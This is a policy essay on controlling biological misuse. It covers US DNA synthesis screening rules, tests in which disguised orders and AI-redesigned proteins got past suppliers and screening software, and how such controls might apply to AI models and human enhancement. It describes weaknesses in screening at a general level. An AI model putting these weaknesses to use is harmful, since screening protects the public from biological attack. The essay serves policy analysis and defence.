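Database checks probably stop people whose records show a serious crime or a link to terrorism, but they cannot reveal what someone intends to do. In 2009 the biosecurity advisory board advised against a stricter national reliability programme for laboratory staff, partly because it found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become dangerous. Database checks do have the advantage of applying to thousands of people instead of billions, because most people, even most biology graduates, never request dangerous agents such as plague bacteria.

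### Screening DNA orders

Checks on laboratory samples matter less if someone can make a virus from its published genetic sequence. Laboratories that need a stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that builds it chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists made poliovirus this way in 2002 and that private groups then began working on ways to prevent misuse. By the middle of that decade, these groups had written software that companies could use to compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. A person looks into any match, and the companies also check whether the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible need.

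For most of this time, screening was voluntary. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that most suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both orders and customers. An old, often repeated estimate gives members about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. However, members that screen compete with companies that save money by not screening. False alarms add to the cost of screening because a trained person must examine each one.

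In April 2024, the federal government made screening a condition of funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. The executive order of May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace the framework as well. They published the new policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. It takes effect in stages, with the last requirements applying from October 2027.

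*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, gives the main rules of the new U.S. policy. Suppliers must send every order of at least 50 DNA letters through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also verify their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. A benchtop machine, which makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't cleared. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. NIST now verifies the screeners, and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

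Two tests suggest why someone other than the supplier should do the checking. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the other test, in which a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The team told the software makers, who updated their tools before the study came out in *Science* in 2025. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful.

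The Microsoft team also found a way to release sensitive details selectively, which the advisory board had been unable to do in 2012. It gave the data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which shares it with researchers who can show that they need it. This worked partly because the team planned it before publishing.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the November policy but listed several gaps. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but worried that NIST might not get the money to do the work. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but that people could still get around it because of the minimum order length and because no one can see orders across suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not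 the many already in use, that it applies only in the United States, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

The largest gap is again private money. NTI notes that suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every supplier. DNA companies support this because a law would also bind their cheaper competitors. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June in which leaders of DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law.

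Other countries are moving in the same direction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes efforts in Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins also expects that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

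*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 of over 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of all suppliers either not screening or failing the test. A buyer who knew which suppliers these were could go straight to them instead of choosing at random, which is why another target is to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are weak.

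### Lists, outcomes and purposes

Scientists could easily check whether a virus was on the 2012 policy's list of 15 agents, but the policy missed every other agent. The 2026 policy covers everything and is therefore much harder to apply. DNA screening also has trouble with lists. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that software that compares orders with a list will probably miss agents designed by AI, and calls for tools that can recognise new threats.

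Broad enhancement fits both approaches less well, because there is no agent to put on a list and no dangerous outcome for a committee to look for. An experiment on a virus has a place, a sponsor and a likely result, so a committee can ask what will happen if it works. If a drug meant to improve planning works, the immediate result is better planning, and any harm happens later in some project that the drug's makers never hear about.

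AI models are easier to judge than people because developers can test them on particular dangerous tasks before release. A rule could apply when a model scores above a certain level or improves novices' performance by a certain amount. Such a rule would still rely on a list, of skills instead of viruses, and would miss any skill that nobody had thought to test. Testing people this way wouldn't make sense, since most of those who would do well are harmless and anyone dangerous could fail on purpose.

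The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to a rule that suits general abilities, because it bans a purpose whatever the means. Criminal law does the same for individuals, and planning a massacre is already a crime whether or not the planner is enhanced. But these rules can be enforced only if someone discovers the purpose. The Soviet biological weapons programme went on for years in large buildings with thousands of staff, some of whom eventually talked. An enhanced person working alone at home would have no colleagues who could reveal the plan. If someone used a hosted AI assistant, the company that runs it might see the requests.

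### When the decision comes

The bird flu case suggests that review should happen before anyone makes something dangerous. Funding review achieves this for experiments, because a proposal usually explains what the scientists hope to produce. The equivalent for AI would be a review before training, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A committee reviewing a model before training would therefore have less information than one reading a proposal about a virus.

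A late decision matters less if the release can be reversed. Publishing a downloadable model is like publishing a paper, since the developer can't get the copies back. With a hosted model, the company can add a safeguard the next day or withdraw the model, so a review after release can still do a lot of good. The company can also release the model to vetted users first, which the journals had no way of doing with the bird flu papers.

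Regulators can withdraw an approved drug, and its effects soon wear off. The choice of an embryo cannot be reversed once a child is born, but about twenty years pass between that choice and the adult's first serious work, which gives governments far more time to adapt than they had with the bird flu papers. A late review is therefore most dangerous for downloadable models, where the change is immediate and permanent.

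### Who has to follow the rules

The voluntary rule made at Asilomar worked because the scientists there, and the agency that funded them, covered nearly everyone able to do the experiments. DNA suppliers covered most of their industry with a voluntary consortium, and have spent years asking for a law to cover the rest. Coverage matters even more for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary safety. A safety rule followed by 95% of laboratories prevents roughly 95% of the accidents, but a determined buyer whose dangerous order is refused by 95% of suppliers may still find one of the other 5%.

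Grant conditions would reach very little enhancement, because private investors pay for most of the leading AI models and patients usually pay for embryo selection themselves. A law that covered everyone selling to American customers, like the one proposed for synthetic DNA, could bind AI companies and clinics in the United States and some abroad. It would do much less about a free model that people can download from anywhere, or about parents who travel to another country for treatment.

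Wider coverage is also more burdensome when it controls ordinary ability. Stopping a few dozen virus experiments mostly affects the scientists involved and whoever might have benefited from the results, while controlling who may become cleverer would affect millions of people's schooling, work and children. Laboratory vetting is a less intrusive model. The authorities leave people free to study biology, and check them when they ask for something that could kill thousands. They could treat enhanced people the same way, without recording who is enhanced.

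### Materials when skill is common

In principle, controls on materials work regardless of how clever an attacker is or what anyone knows about their values. A benchtop machine that blocks unauthorised jobs, for example, blocks them however skilled the user is. Such controls therefore suit broad enhancement, which makes skill common but leaves materials as scarce as before. However, to offset the 43-fold growth in able and malicious people in the earlier threshold calculation, a new control would have to stop about 98% of them.

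Greater ability can also weaken such controls. Broad enhancement includes better persuasion, which would help someone convince a supplier that a fake laboratory is real, as Harris did with very little skill. A better planner is more likely to find a supplier that doesn't screen, and a better scientist may need fewer materials or know how to replace one that is hard to get. Controls that rely on one employee's judgement will therefore weaken faster than those that need approval from several independent people or from a verified machine. The November policy moves toward the second kind by having both the screener and the supplier report suspicious orders to the authorities.

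These controls also need a scarce material to act on. A biological attacker has to obtain a pathogen, but someone attacking a water company's computers needs only a laptop and an internet connection. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large supply of specialised chips needed to train a leading model, which governments already restrict exports of. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so limiting chips can slow the development of new models but does little to stop people from using one they have already downloaded. Defence against cyberattacks therefore depends on patching software and on what AI companies allow their hosted models to do.
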